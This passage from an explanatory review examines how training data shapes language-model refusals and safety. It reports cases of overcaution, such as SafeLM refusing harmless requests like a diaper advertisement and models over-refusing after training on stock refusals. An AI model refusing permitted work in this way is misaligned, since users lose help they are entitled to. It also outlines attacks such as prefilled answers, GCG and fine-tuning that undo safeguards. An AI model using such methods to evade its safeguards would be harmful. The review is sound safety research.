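| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 points |
| Warning labels and SafeBeam added | about 8% | about −12 points |

Deleting harmful pages made the model slightly less safe, and every later step made it safer. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. This may not hold for specialist knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, because a model that lacks the facts can provide little dangerous information even when it complies.

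The researchers say moral education brought the largest gain, but in their own figures it lowered the success rate by less than the rewritten pages or the refusals did. The size of each drop also depends on the order in which they added the data. Moral education might have helped more if they had added it before the refusal dialogues, which taught some of the same lessons. The last row combines new data with a new way of generating text, so only part of that drop can be due to training data. When the researchers added the labels during fine-tuning instead of pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

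*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this work with models of the same size and some of the same researchers. The team introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never, and used only safe pages until then. The base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the rewritten pages and refusals started after 20% or 60%, while SafeBeam worked best when the labels were there from the start.

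This supports the finding that deletion works less well than rewriting and refusals. It does not confirm that deletion is worse than doing nothing, because Sam and colleagues did not include a model trained on unfiltered text. That claim rests mainly on the 5-point difference in the table.

### Safety labels after every hundred words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that a model trained on a perfectly safe corpus could still give harmful answers, because it can work them out from harmless facts. They demonstrated this with an artificial world of invented drugs and symptoms. They classed "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, since patients need to know about side effects, but classed the reverse, that heart failure can be caused with drug B, as harmful because it tells someone how to hurt a person.

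Li, Tang and colleagues deleted every harmful sentence and trained a very small model on the rest. They then taught it to refuse harmful questions. When they supplied the first word of the answer, the model still gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time, so it had learned to reverse the harmless sentences. The rate was higher, at 43.0%, when they rewrote the harmful sentences as warnings instead of deleting them. Deleting the side effects along with the harmful sentences brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because some permitted questions were about the deleted side effects.

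Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, divides each document into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage, a small classifier adds a label that marks it as safe or names the type of harm. Each "unsafe" label is followed by the token that normally ends a text, although the rest of the document still comes after it. The model therefore learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the text is harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues added the same labels to the example answers in supervised fine-tuning.

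They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with labels in pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests under attack. In the first test, the attacker wrote the opening characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The other two tests used GCG attacks on different sets of requests.

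| Labels added in | Answer started by attacker | GCG, AdvBench requests | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the reduction in harmful answers came from labels in the fine-tuning data, which cut the rate from 64.2% to 17.7% in the first test without any change to pretraining. Labels in the pretraining data did not help on their own, and on one set of requests the model did much worse with them. But when the fine-tuning data was also labeled, they reduced harmful answers by another 10 percentage points. The effect of the pretraining labels depended heavily on fine-tuning, so a researcher who tested only base models or only one kind of fine-tuning would misjudge what the pretraining data contributed.

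The protection also depends on who controls the model. Li, Tang and colleagues first assumed that a company could mix some of its own safety examples into any later fine-tuning and prompt the model to begin each reply with a label. With these measures, a model fine-tuned on harmful answers complied with 7% of harmful requests. Without them, as when anyone can download the weights, it complied with 79.5%.

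### Did safer pretraining cause more over-refusal?

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested SafeLM and found that it refused some plainly harmless requests. One user asked for an advertisement for a more comfortable diaper, and SafeLM declined to help promote products, especially ones for children. Another asked for a Japan trip itinerary written in the style of Shakespeare, and SafeLM called the request culturally inappropriate.

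SafeLM gave a helpful answer to 88.7% of 300 everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for the standard model and 96.0% for the model with safety labels. That is about 34, 19 and 12 failures, respectively. SafeLM probably refuses more than the standard model, but the paper's word, "severe", seems strong for a difference of 15 requests. The difference between the standard and labelled models could be due to chance.

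*Safety Pretraining* reports, by contrast, that on 300 harmless requests about controversial subjects, SafeLM did no worse than a model pretrained on ordinary web text and gave more helpful answers. But the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

The choice of comparison model could explain the disagreement. Maini, Goyal and colleagues gave both of their models the same post-training. Li, Tang and colleagues compared SafeLM with models that had different fine-tuning data and a sixth as much pretraining text. SafeLM's refusal to advertise diapers might therefore come from its fine-tuning examples rather than the refusals in its pretraining corpus.

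Sam and colleagues provide some evidence for this. If refusals in pretraining caused over-refusal, the models that started seeing refusals earlier, and so saw more of them, should have refused more harmless requests. They refused slightly fewer with ordinary text generation but slightly more with SafeBeam, so the generation method may also contribute.

None of these experiments tested harmless work with hateful text, such as rewriting an abusive comment politely. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chat models sometimes refuse this task, and that the comments they refuse to rewrite are generally more toxic than average. A model that recognises toxicity better might refuse less often, because it could distinguish the comment's content from the user's purpose, or more often, because it notices the toxicity more readily. Giving the task to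 the models pretrained on different shares of 4chan data, after identical post-training, would test this directly.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

The largest model in these experiments had 4 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 2 billion. Their success rates also depend heavily on the details of training and testing. On prompts from the same collection of unfinished harmful text, the standard base model in *Safety Pretraining* produced harmful continuations 44% of the time, while the one in *Beyond Safe Data*, which had the same architecture and size, did so 9.9% of the time. Differences between models within one study are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

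Larger models may need less added toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues' best mixture contained about 2 billion tokens from 4chan. A corpus the size of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would contain that much toxic text if only 0.03% of the corpus was toxic text that the filters missed. A large filtered corpus may therefore already have enough toxic examples if their number is what matters, but perhaps not if their share of the corpus matters. The experiment can't separate the two because the number and share rose together. A larger model also has more dimensions, which should reduce the pressure on unrelated concepts to share a direction.

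Li, Tang and colleagues compared models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At every size, models with labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning resisted attacks best. But among models with labels only in fine-tuning, larger ones were much better at recognising harmful text, which narrowed the gap. If that trend continues, changes to pretraining text will matter less for large commercial models than for these small ones, at least when the attacker cannot retrain them. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest labelling only the later part of a large model's corpus, which would cost less and might keep most of the benefit.

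## Removing medical, biological and hacking knowledge from training data

Developers delete toxic text from training data to change how a model writes. They can also delete text to keep a model from learning a subject, such as how to make a virus more infectious or how to break into a computer. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading developers filter some data for safety. A model that hasn't learned a subject because of filtering may give evasive replies about it or refuse more readily, even if nobody wrote refusals about that subject for its training.

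### Lacking knowledge and withholding it

As with censored political subjects, a model may lack knowledge of a filtered subject or may have it and withhold it. The difference matters for safety because an attacker can often extract withheld facts with a cleverly worded prompt or a little fine-tuning, but has to supply any facts the model never learned.

A model's lack of knowledge can look like caution to a user. Rathi and Radford asked several small models whether diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, can be corrected. The model trained on unfiltered text described laser surgery and injections. A model trained with medical words removed answered yes, warned that therapy is not one-size-fits-all, advised people to "approach the process with empathy and understanding", and then answered no. Someone who received this reply might think the developer had told the model to be careful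 with medical advice, when in fact it had almost no medical knowledge.

However, a model that lacks knowledge of a topic doesn't always seem cautious about it. When asked how adults get botulism, another of the filtered models attributed the illness to "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". A count of refusals would classify this response as compliance.

If a developer has trained a model to decline questions it cannot answer, a gap in the pretraining text will also lead to more refusals. The missing text and the fine-tuning examples both contribute to these refusals.

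### Removing medicine from small models

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering training data could remove dangerous knowledge without damaging related abilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology.

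They first had to decide what counted as medicine. They included symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology, virology and neurology, and left out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. A classifier then found the medical text, which they filtered in three different ways:

- Document filtering deletes every page that the classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking keeps the page, but the training program ignores the model's predictions of medical tokens. The model still reads those tokens as context for the rest of the page.
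- Token removal also ignores those predictions, and replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so that the model never reads it.

Filtering individual tokens requires a classifier that uses context, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. About 11% of the token classifier's labels differed from the reference labels, which were also imperfect.

Document filtering is much less precise. The document classifier labelled 18% of pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens, so at least 59% of the original pages must have contained some medical text but stayed in the corpus.

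#### How much medical ability the models lost

Rathi and Radford expressed the damage as a compute slowdown. They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute needed by an unfiltered model

Both document filtering and token removal became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the document-filtered model on medical text with about one-thirtieth of the computing power, and the token-removal model with less than one seven-thousandth.

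The figure of 7,000 is probably imprecise. The usual rule for compute-optimal training is that compute grows with the square of model size, so the 61-million-parameter model would have used about 900 times less compute than the largest one, and a ratio of 7,000 would lie outside the range of the main experiment. The measure also favours token filtering, because a model that isn't trained to predict medical words will predict them badly even if it understands them. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions.

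On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not affect them in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. When the models answered health questions in their own words, token filtering made the answers 10 times less correct by one figure in the paper and up to 20 times less correct by another. Document filtering did less damage. Answers to ordinary requests hardly changed.

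The knowledge was also hard to restore. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with an unfiltered model to which they had applied RMU, an "unlearning" method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject. At the largest size, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, whose predictions improved steeply within the first few steps. We would expect this if unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge and token removal had prevented the model from acquiring it. Document filtering was much less durable, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model.

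### The same refusal training after different pretraining

A developer that filters out dangerous biology may still want its chatbot to refuse questions about it instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes this harder to teach. They took four 1.8-billion-parameter models, one for each kind of filtering and one unfiltered baseline, which had all received the same chat training. They then fine-tuned all four on the same two kinds of example:

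- common health questions from a collection called HealthSearchQA, each followed by a one-sentence refusal
- ordinary requests from a collection called Alpaca, each followed by a normal answer

They tested the models on questions held back from the same collections, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which replies were refusals. The models were meant to refuse the health questions and answer the ordinary requests. They repeated the refusal training three times with different random starting points.

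| Filtering during pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the baseline rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Slightly above its own rate for ordinary requests | Nearly as high as for health questions |

Only token removal made the refusals more accurate. The unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the health questions, because twice its rate cannot exceed 100%. It therefore had much room to improve. The result may not apply to commercial models, which learn refusals from far more examples.

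Still, this is unusually direct evidence about the effect of pretraining data. The four models were the same size and were fine-tuned on the same examples, yet one refused health questions twice as often as another. By the swap test, pretraining data explains that difference, and examining only the fine-tuning data would not have revealed the cause.

How Rathi and Radford removed the text mattered as much as its subject. All three filters targeted medicine, but the model trained with document filtering barely distinguished the questions it should refuse from other questions. A commercial chatbot that behaved this way would refuse many questions it should answer.

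Document filtering doesn't always make refusals indiscriminate, because the form of the refusal also matters. In a second version of the experiment, Rathi and Radford taught the models to refuse health questions with a single special token instead of a sentence. The token-removal model again refused far more health questions than the baseline. But the document-filtered model now rarely refused ordinary requests, and it refused health questions only slightly less often than the baseline.

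### Why unfamiliar text may be easier to refuse

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training was easier for the token-removal model because it only had to distinguish the kinds of text it had been trained on from the kinds it hadn't. The baseline had to learn to refuse questions about one familiar subject while answering questions about others.

This finding seems to conflict with the work on toxicity, in which adding some 4chan posts to the training text made toxic output easier to suppress. Rathi and Radford argue that the two findings are compatible. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so filtering out medical text makes medical questions unfamiliar to the model. Toxic writing mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a model trained without hateful posts can't identify them by unfamiliar vocabulary, and it has had fewer examples from which to learn the difference.

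The explanation is plausible, but the loss-masking results complicate it. The masked model was not trained to predict medical tokens either, yet it refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. Exposure to medical words as context may have been enough to make them familiar. That would also help explain the document-filtering result, because the document-filtered model encountered medical words on the many pages that stayed in the corpus.

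Rathi and Radford also tested whether the models could recognise medical text by training simple classifiers on the models' activations to separate medical tokens from other tokens. The classifiers worked slightly less well on the filtered models than on the baseline, and the gap was smaller for larger models. Token removal therefore did not give the model more information about which questions were medical. It may have made that information easier to use in fine-tuning, but no experiment tested this directly.

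#### Telling one medical subject from another

If filtered models treat all of medicine as unfamiliar, they should be poor at distinguishing one part of medicine from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with papers on neurology and infectious disease. The token-filtered models separated either subject from non-medical text about as well as the baseline, but they were much worse at separating the two subjects from each other. The document-filtered model did better than the token-filtered models.

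This limits what a developer can do after filtering. Suppose a company removes all text about viruses, then trains its model to refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous and to answer questions about flu vaccines. The model would have to distinguish between questions on a subject it had barely read about. It might well refuse both kinds, and any answers it gave about vaccines would be poor. However, the comparison of neurology with infectious disease used the smallest models, and larger ones may do better.

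Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is an imprecise way to handle knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users an unfiltered one. Two people could then get very different answers about a virus from the same company's models because the models were trained on different data.

### Removing text related to biological weapons

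In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models and text closer to the real danger. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, where refusals offer little protection because fine-tuning can usually undo them within a few hundred steps.

They could not responsibly test knowledge of how to make weapons, so they measured "proxy" knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover subjects such as virology with military uses, the genetic engineering of viruses, and the history and features of biological weapons. These facts are not dangerous in themselves, but a person who knows them is more likely to know dangerous ones.

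O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion, the midtraining stage, included more scientific and instructional text. They stopped at 550 billion because the unfiltered model had reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%, and they preferred to use their remaining compute for more filtering experiments.

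The filter had two stages. Llama 3.3 70B first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents about the unwanted subject, and any training document with at least two of these terms went on to the second stage. About 92% of the pretraining documents were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the flagged documents to delete. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

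The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter deleted every flagged document without using the classifier, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed only 4.96% of the documents. It therefore kept nearly half of the midtraining documents that the strong filter deleted. Many of these were probably about ordinary biology or medicine.

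#### What the filtered models could and could not do

Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the unwanted subject about as well as the best post-training methods did, and it was much harder to reverse. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training methods could.

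O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, even though the strong filter deleted many harmless documents. This is encouraging, but tests of general ability can miss a narrow loss. A model might do as well as before on general science and still give a student a vague answer about how a particular pathogen spreads. Rathi and Radford found a small loss in biology, the subject closest to the one they removed.

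The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had found it. This supports testing for ignorance by giving a model the facts, but it also means that filtering alone cannot stop a model with web access from using such information.

To address this weakness, the researchers added circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. It helped when an attacker put harmful information in the prompt, so it complemented filtering the training data. But none of the defences worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model before supplying the information.

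None of these results measure how often a model refuses. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models no formal instruction training because the models only needed to answer test questions. The study shows that filtering can keep a model from learning a subject, but we don't know whether a chatbot built on the same model would acknowledge the gap, refuse or make up an answer.

#### Why filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour

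These results look much better than those in *Safety Pretraining*, where deleting harmful pages left a model slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues expected filtering to work because an attacker would find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour from a model that had never learned the necessary facts. This reasoning applies only to harm that requires specialist knowledge.

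A model needs many specific facts to help someone modify a virus, and those facts appear in a small share of documents with distinctive vocabulary. It doesn't need such facts to write an insult or a threatening letter. Any large corpus teaches it the words, the grammar and the general idea of cruelty, and a few examples in the prompt or in fine-tuning can then get it to write abusive text. Deleting hateful pages therefore removes only some of the material that could teach a model to be hateful.

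The difference is one of degree, because models can also work out some facts that a filter has removed, as Li, Tang and colleagues found with fictional drugs. Real biology is far more complicated, but if a filter removes only the dangerous conclusions, a capable model may still be able to work some of them out from what remains.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. The largest models in either study were hundreds of times smaller than the biggest open-weight models of 2026.

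### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the model's training but kept general coding. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

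Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts, which gives outsiders something close to a retraining experiment on a commercial model. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%.

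The cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model kept most of its gain in hacking ability. The score rose 47.7 points from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, about 83% of the 57.2 points it would have risen without the cuts.

Filtering removed much less hacking ability than medical ability, likely for at least two reasons. First, finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing and repairing programs, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. Second, a capable model can still devise an attack whose description was filtered out, because the filter can't remove the model's general understanding of software.

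Moonshot AI also filtered late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found hacking material in its midtraining text and reinforcement learning tasks and removed it from both. This could not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned in pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through pretraining, although their models were thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

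#### Did the cuts make the model refuse more?

Moonshot's scores count solved tasks, so refusals and failed attempts both lower them. The fall from 90.5% to 81% could therefore reflect lost skill, lost willingness or both. Removing reinforcement learning tasks could plausibly affect willingness, because rewarding a model for exploiting software teaches it to attempt such work as well as how to do it.

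The best available evidence on refusal comes from tests of Kimi K3 by American and British government institutes, published by NIST, the American standards agency. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks, so its low scores came at least partly from a lack of skill and are not evidence of caution.

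To measure the cuts' effect on K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could run both versions on the same tasks and count refusals, failed attempts and successes separately. The tasks could include harmless security work, such as explaining a published flaw or repairing vulnerable code. If the released model attempted this work as often as the other version but did it less well, the cuts had reduced its skill. If it declined more often, they had also made it less willing to help, even though Moonshot had added no refusals to the training data.

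## One pretrained model, different fine-tuning data

Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro came from the same pretrained model and differed only in their later training. Other companies and researchers have produced similar sets of models. If one model in such a set refuses a question that another answers, the web text they were pretrained on can't explain the difference.

### Llama, DeepSeek-R1-70B and R1 1776

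In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller models based on Llama and Qwen, made by distillation, which means fine-tuning one model on the outputs of another. The largest, DeepSeek-R1-70B, is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on samples of R1's reasoning, according to SCRP (2025), a computing service at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. DeepSeek also tags the model "llama" in its repository. Meta released only a post-trained version of Llama 3.3, so the model already had Meta's safety training when DeepSeek started fine-tuning it.

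The American search company Perplexity then trained R1 to answer the political questions it had avoided, and called the result R1 1776. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the full-size version, but there is also a 70B version built on DeepSeek-R1-70B. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and that Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts about them, in several languages, from users who had consented. Perplexity also gathered factual answers to train on, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*.

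*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compares the topics that the three 70B models refuse. It counts a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of six requests about it. The table leaves out a few topics, such as financial advice. Its last column describes a compressed version of R1 1776.

| Topics | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | R1 1776 70B, compressed |
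|---|---|---|---|
| 13 harmful subjects, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Intellectual property, legal issues | Answered | Refused | Refused |
| Drugs, academic dishonesty, workplace issues, environmental destruction | Answered | Refused | Answered |
| 10 subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan, human rights and censorship | Answered | Refused | Refused |
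| Protests, subversive content | Answered | Refused | Answered |

Llama answered requests on all 12 subjects that are sensitive in China, while DeepSeek-R1-70B refused them all. Both models were pretrained on Meta's corpus, not a Chinese developer's, so DeepSeek's fine-tuning must have caused the difference. Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and American models could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

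The wording of the refusals also suggests that they came from R1. When R1 refuses outright, it typically replies "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and adds that it is an AI assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. DeepSeek-R1-70B used the same opening sentence, usually after skipping its reasoning. In a balanced sample of 300 replies, Rager and colleagues found that the model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of refusals. But about 40% of the replies without reasoning were not refusals, and these included short ordinary answers and longer ones that followed official Chinese positions.

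DeepSeek-R1-70B also refused six non-political topics that Llama answered, including academic dishonesty and environmental destruction. The fine-tuning seems to have made the model more cautious outside politics too. The differences may be smaller than they appear in the table, because a model counts as answering if it declines two of six requests but as refusing if it declines three.

#### Refusals that came back after compression

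Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run. The compressed R1 1776 used 8 bits for each weight instead of 16. It refused to discuss 10 of the 12 subjects that are sensitive in China, while the uncompressed version refused none of those 10.

Both versions had the same training, so training data can't explain the difference between them. But the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's data, since the compressed model used the same stock sentence. Training on Perplexity's 40,000 prompts had apparently suppressed those refusals without removing them, and rounding the weights brought them back.

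Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to its customers and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A researcher who tested R1 1776 through the company's API before then might have concluded that the new training data had hardly worked. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used the same API and found no censored replies to 10,030 prompts. Their paper appeared in May, so they may have run the test after the fix.

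#### A conflicting result for DeepSeek-R1-70B

Naseh and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-70B and found that it censored only 0.15% of their 10,030 prompts, or about 15, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The prompts were in English, about 90% came from Reddit and Twitter, and the full R1 censors all of them. Naseh and colleagues counted a reply as censored if it was an outright refusal or a stock statement favourable to China in place of an answer. Most of the few censored replies from the six distilled models concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

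The two teams' different requests may explain some of the disagreement. Rager and colleagues had the tested model write its own requests about each topic, and counted a refusal to write them as censorship. A model might refuse to write questions about "subversive content" but answer a Reddit user's question about trade with China. The teams may also have formatted their prompts differently, which can greatly change how often a model refuses. The definition of censorship can't explain the disagreement, because Naseh and colleagues counted more kinds of reply as censorship than Rager and colleagues did.

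DeepSeek's examples probably gave Llama some political refusals, since DeepSeek's stock sentence appeared in both studies. But a user asking ordinary questions about China might rarely see one. The comparison shows that fine-tuning can transfer refusals from one model to another, but how often they occur remains uncertain.

### How many examples it takes

DeepSeek has not published the roughly 800,000 examples it used for distillation, so nobody outside the company can count the refusals among them. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, controlled the number of safety examples in their fine-tuning data. They took 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers from the Alpaca collection and added 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They fine-tuned the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture.

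The safety examples came from questions people had written to provoke harmful replies from a model. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe answers, mostly refusals. In one, it began by apologising that "as an AI language model" it could not explain how to break into a house.

When fine-tuned without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding as few as 100 safety examples made its replies less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the fine-tuning mixture) made them much less harmful. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed, and the other two models showed similar patterns.

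The model trained with 2,000 safety examples also gave over-cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With only 50 prompts, the rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests with alarming words.

The measure of harm also has weaknesses. Bianchi and colleagues relied mainly on a model that scored replies from 0 to 4. They had trained it only on conversations with people trying to provoke harm, and it gave high harm scores even to helpful answers to innocent requests. However, OpenAI's moderation system and a manual comparison of replies supported the overall result.

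The form of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), it complied with more harmful instructions. Some of the caution it learned from questions did not carry over to instructions.

They also found that a model's stance did not predict its willingness to help. Even the model without safety examples usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the claim. The safety examples narrowed this gap by making the model less willing to write such arguments.

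#### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Far fewer examples can be enough to change how a model handles a single topic. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples and added up to 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With 30 added, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed close to those of the model trained without them.

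Most of these replies were stock political statements rather than refusals, so the model mainly learned to deflect. In another version of the test, Naseh and colleagues added only ten randomly chosen examples, and the model censored 82% of the questions. When they replaced all ten answers with the same refusal sentence, the rate rose to 98.5%.

As the number of Taiwan examples rose, the model also censored more questions about other topics sensitive in China and more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. Qwen is a Chinese model, so it may have learned this behaviour more easily than Llama would. Repeating the test with a Llama model would show whether so few examples are enough for a model with no earlier training from a Chinese developer.

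### The wording and order of a safety answer

Bianchi and colleagues changed the number of safety examples. Kim and Kim took 256 examples from the same collection, rewrote the answers in seven ways, and fine-tuned the same base models on each version. Their finding that a stock refusal causes over-refusal came from one part of this experiment.

The table shows how often two of the models properly answered harmless prompts from XSTest and complied with harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct.

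| Safety answers in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful complied with | Mistral 7B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: harmful complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock refusal in the middle of the explanation | 58% | 3% | 57% | 2% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
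| Explanation only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Explanation in general terms | 66% | 2% | 69% | 3% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Moving the stock refusal from the start to the end of each safety answer in the fine-tuning data raised Llama's score on harmless prompts by 21 percentage points, although the answers contained nearly the same words. A model writes from left to right, so if every safety answer opens with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", the choice of whether to refuse comes before any text about the request. An alarming word such as "shoot" may be enough to trigger the opening, and the rest of the refusal follows.

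Kim and Kim found some evidence for this by tracing which words in 79 harmless XSTest prompts most influenced Llama's replies. After training on explanations alone, the most influential words were relevant to the meaning of the request in 78 cases. After training on answers that opened with a stock refusal, they were relevant in only 7 cases, and in 48 they were merely alarming.

Kim and Kim also tried putting "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation. Llama then answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 71% with explanations alone and 39% with a stock refusal before them. The polite phrase has no connection to safety, yet it lowered the rate by 27 percentage points, nearly as much as the 32-point drop from the stock refusal. When they instead used 15 different refusal sentences, the model answered 55%. Much of the over-refusal apparently came from repeating one opening,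 which fits the strong effect of the fixed refusal sentence in the Taiwan experiment.

Explanations that named the requested act gave the best results on harmless prompts. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" identifies what is wrong with a particular request, while "this kind of behavior is illegal" could be a reply to almost any request. Both models complied with a few more harmful requests after this training than after training on answers that began with a stock refusal. On four harder test sets designed to trick the model, explanations alone worked about as well as explanations with a stock refusal, with average compliance of 20% and 21% for Llama. Stock refusals without explanations did worse, at 25%.

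The effect can occur without changing a model's weights. Kim and Kim gave the original Llama base model five example exchanges in its prompt, two of them about safety. It answered 52% of the harmless prompts when the safety examples contained a stock refusal and an explanation, and 81% when they contained only the explanation. A base model can already predict how an assistant might refuse, and it seems to copy the style of whatever examples it is given.

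These models were small and were fine-tuned on only 256 safety examples, far fewer than commercial developers use. Kim and Kim report the same trend with larger safety datasets and other model sizes, but they tested no model with more than 80 billion parameters.

### Training for a warmer tone

Fine-tuning can change refusals even when nobody intends it to. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models to sound friendlier. They took 1,617 public conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They sampled the conversations equally from six types, one of which was refusals, but GPT-4o was supposed to keep each refusal and only make its wording kinder.

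To check that any effects came from the warm tone, they also trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. They then gave each model 14,000 prompts built from 500 medical exam questions, with additions such as a remark about the user's mood. The table shows the number of refusals.

| Model | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 708 | 56 | Not trained |
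| Llama 3.1 70B | 633 | 50 | 710 |
| Mistral Small | 60 | 91 | Not trained |
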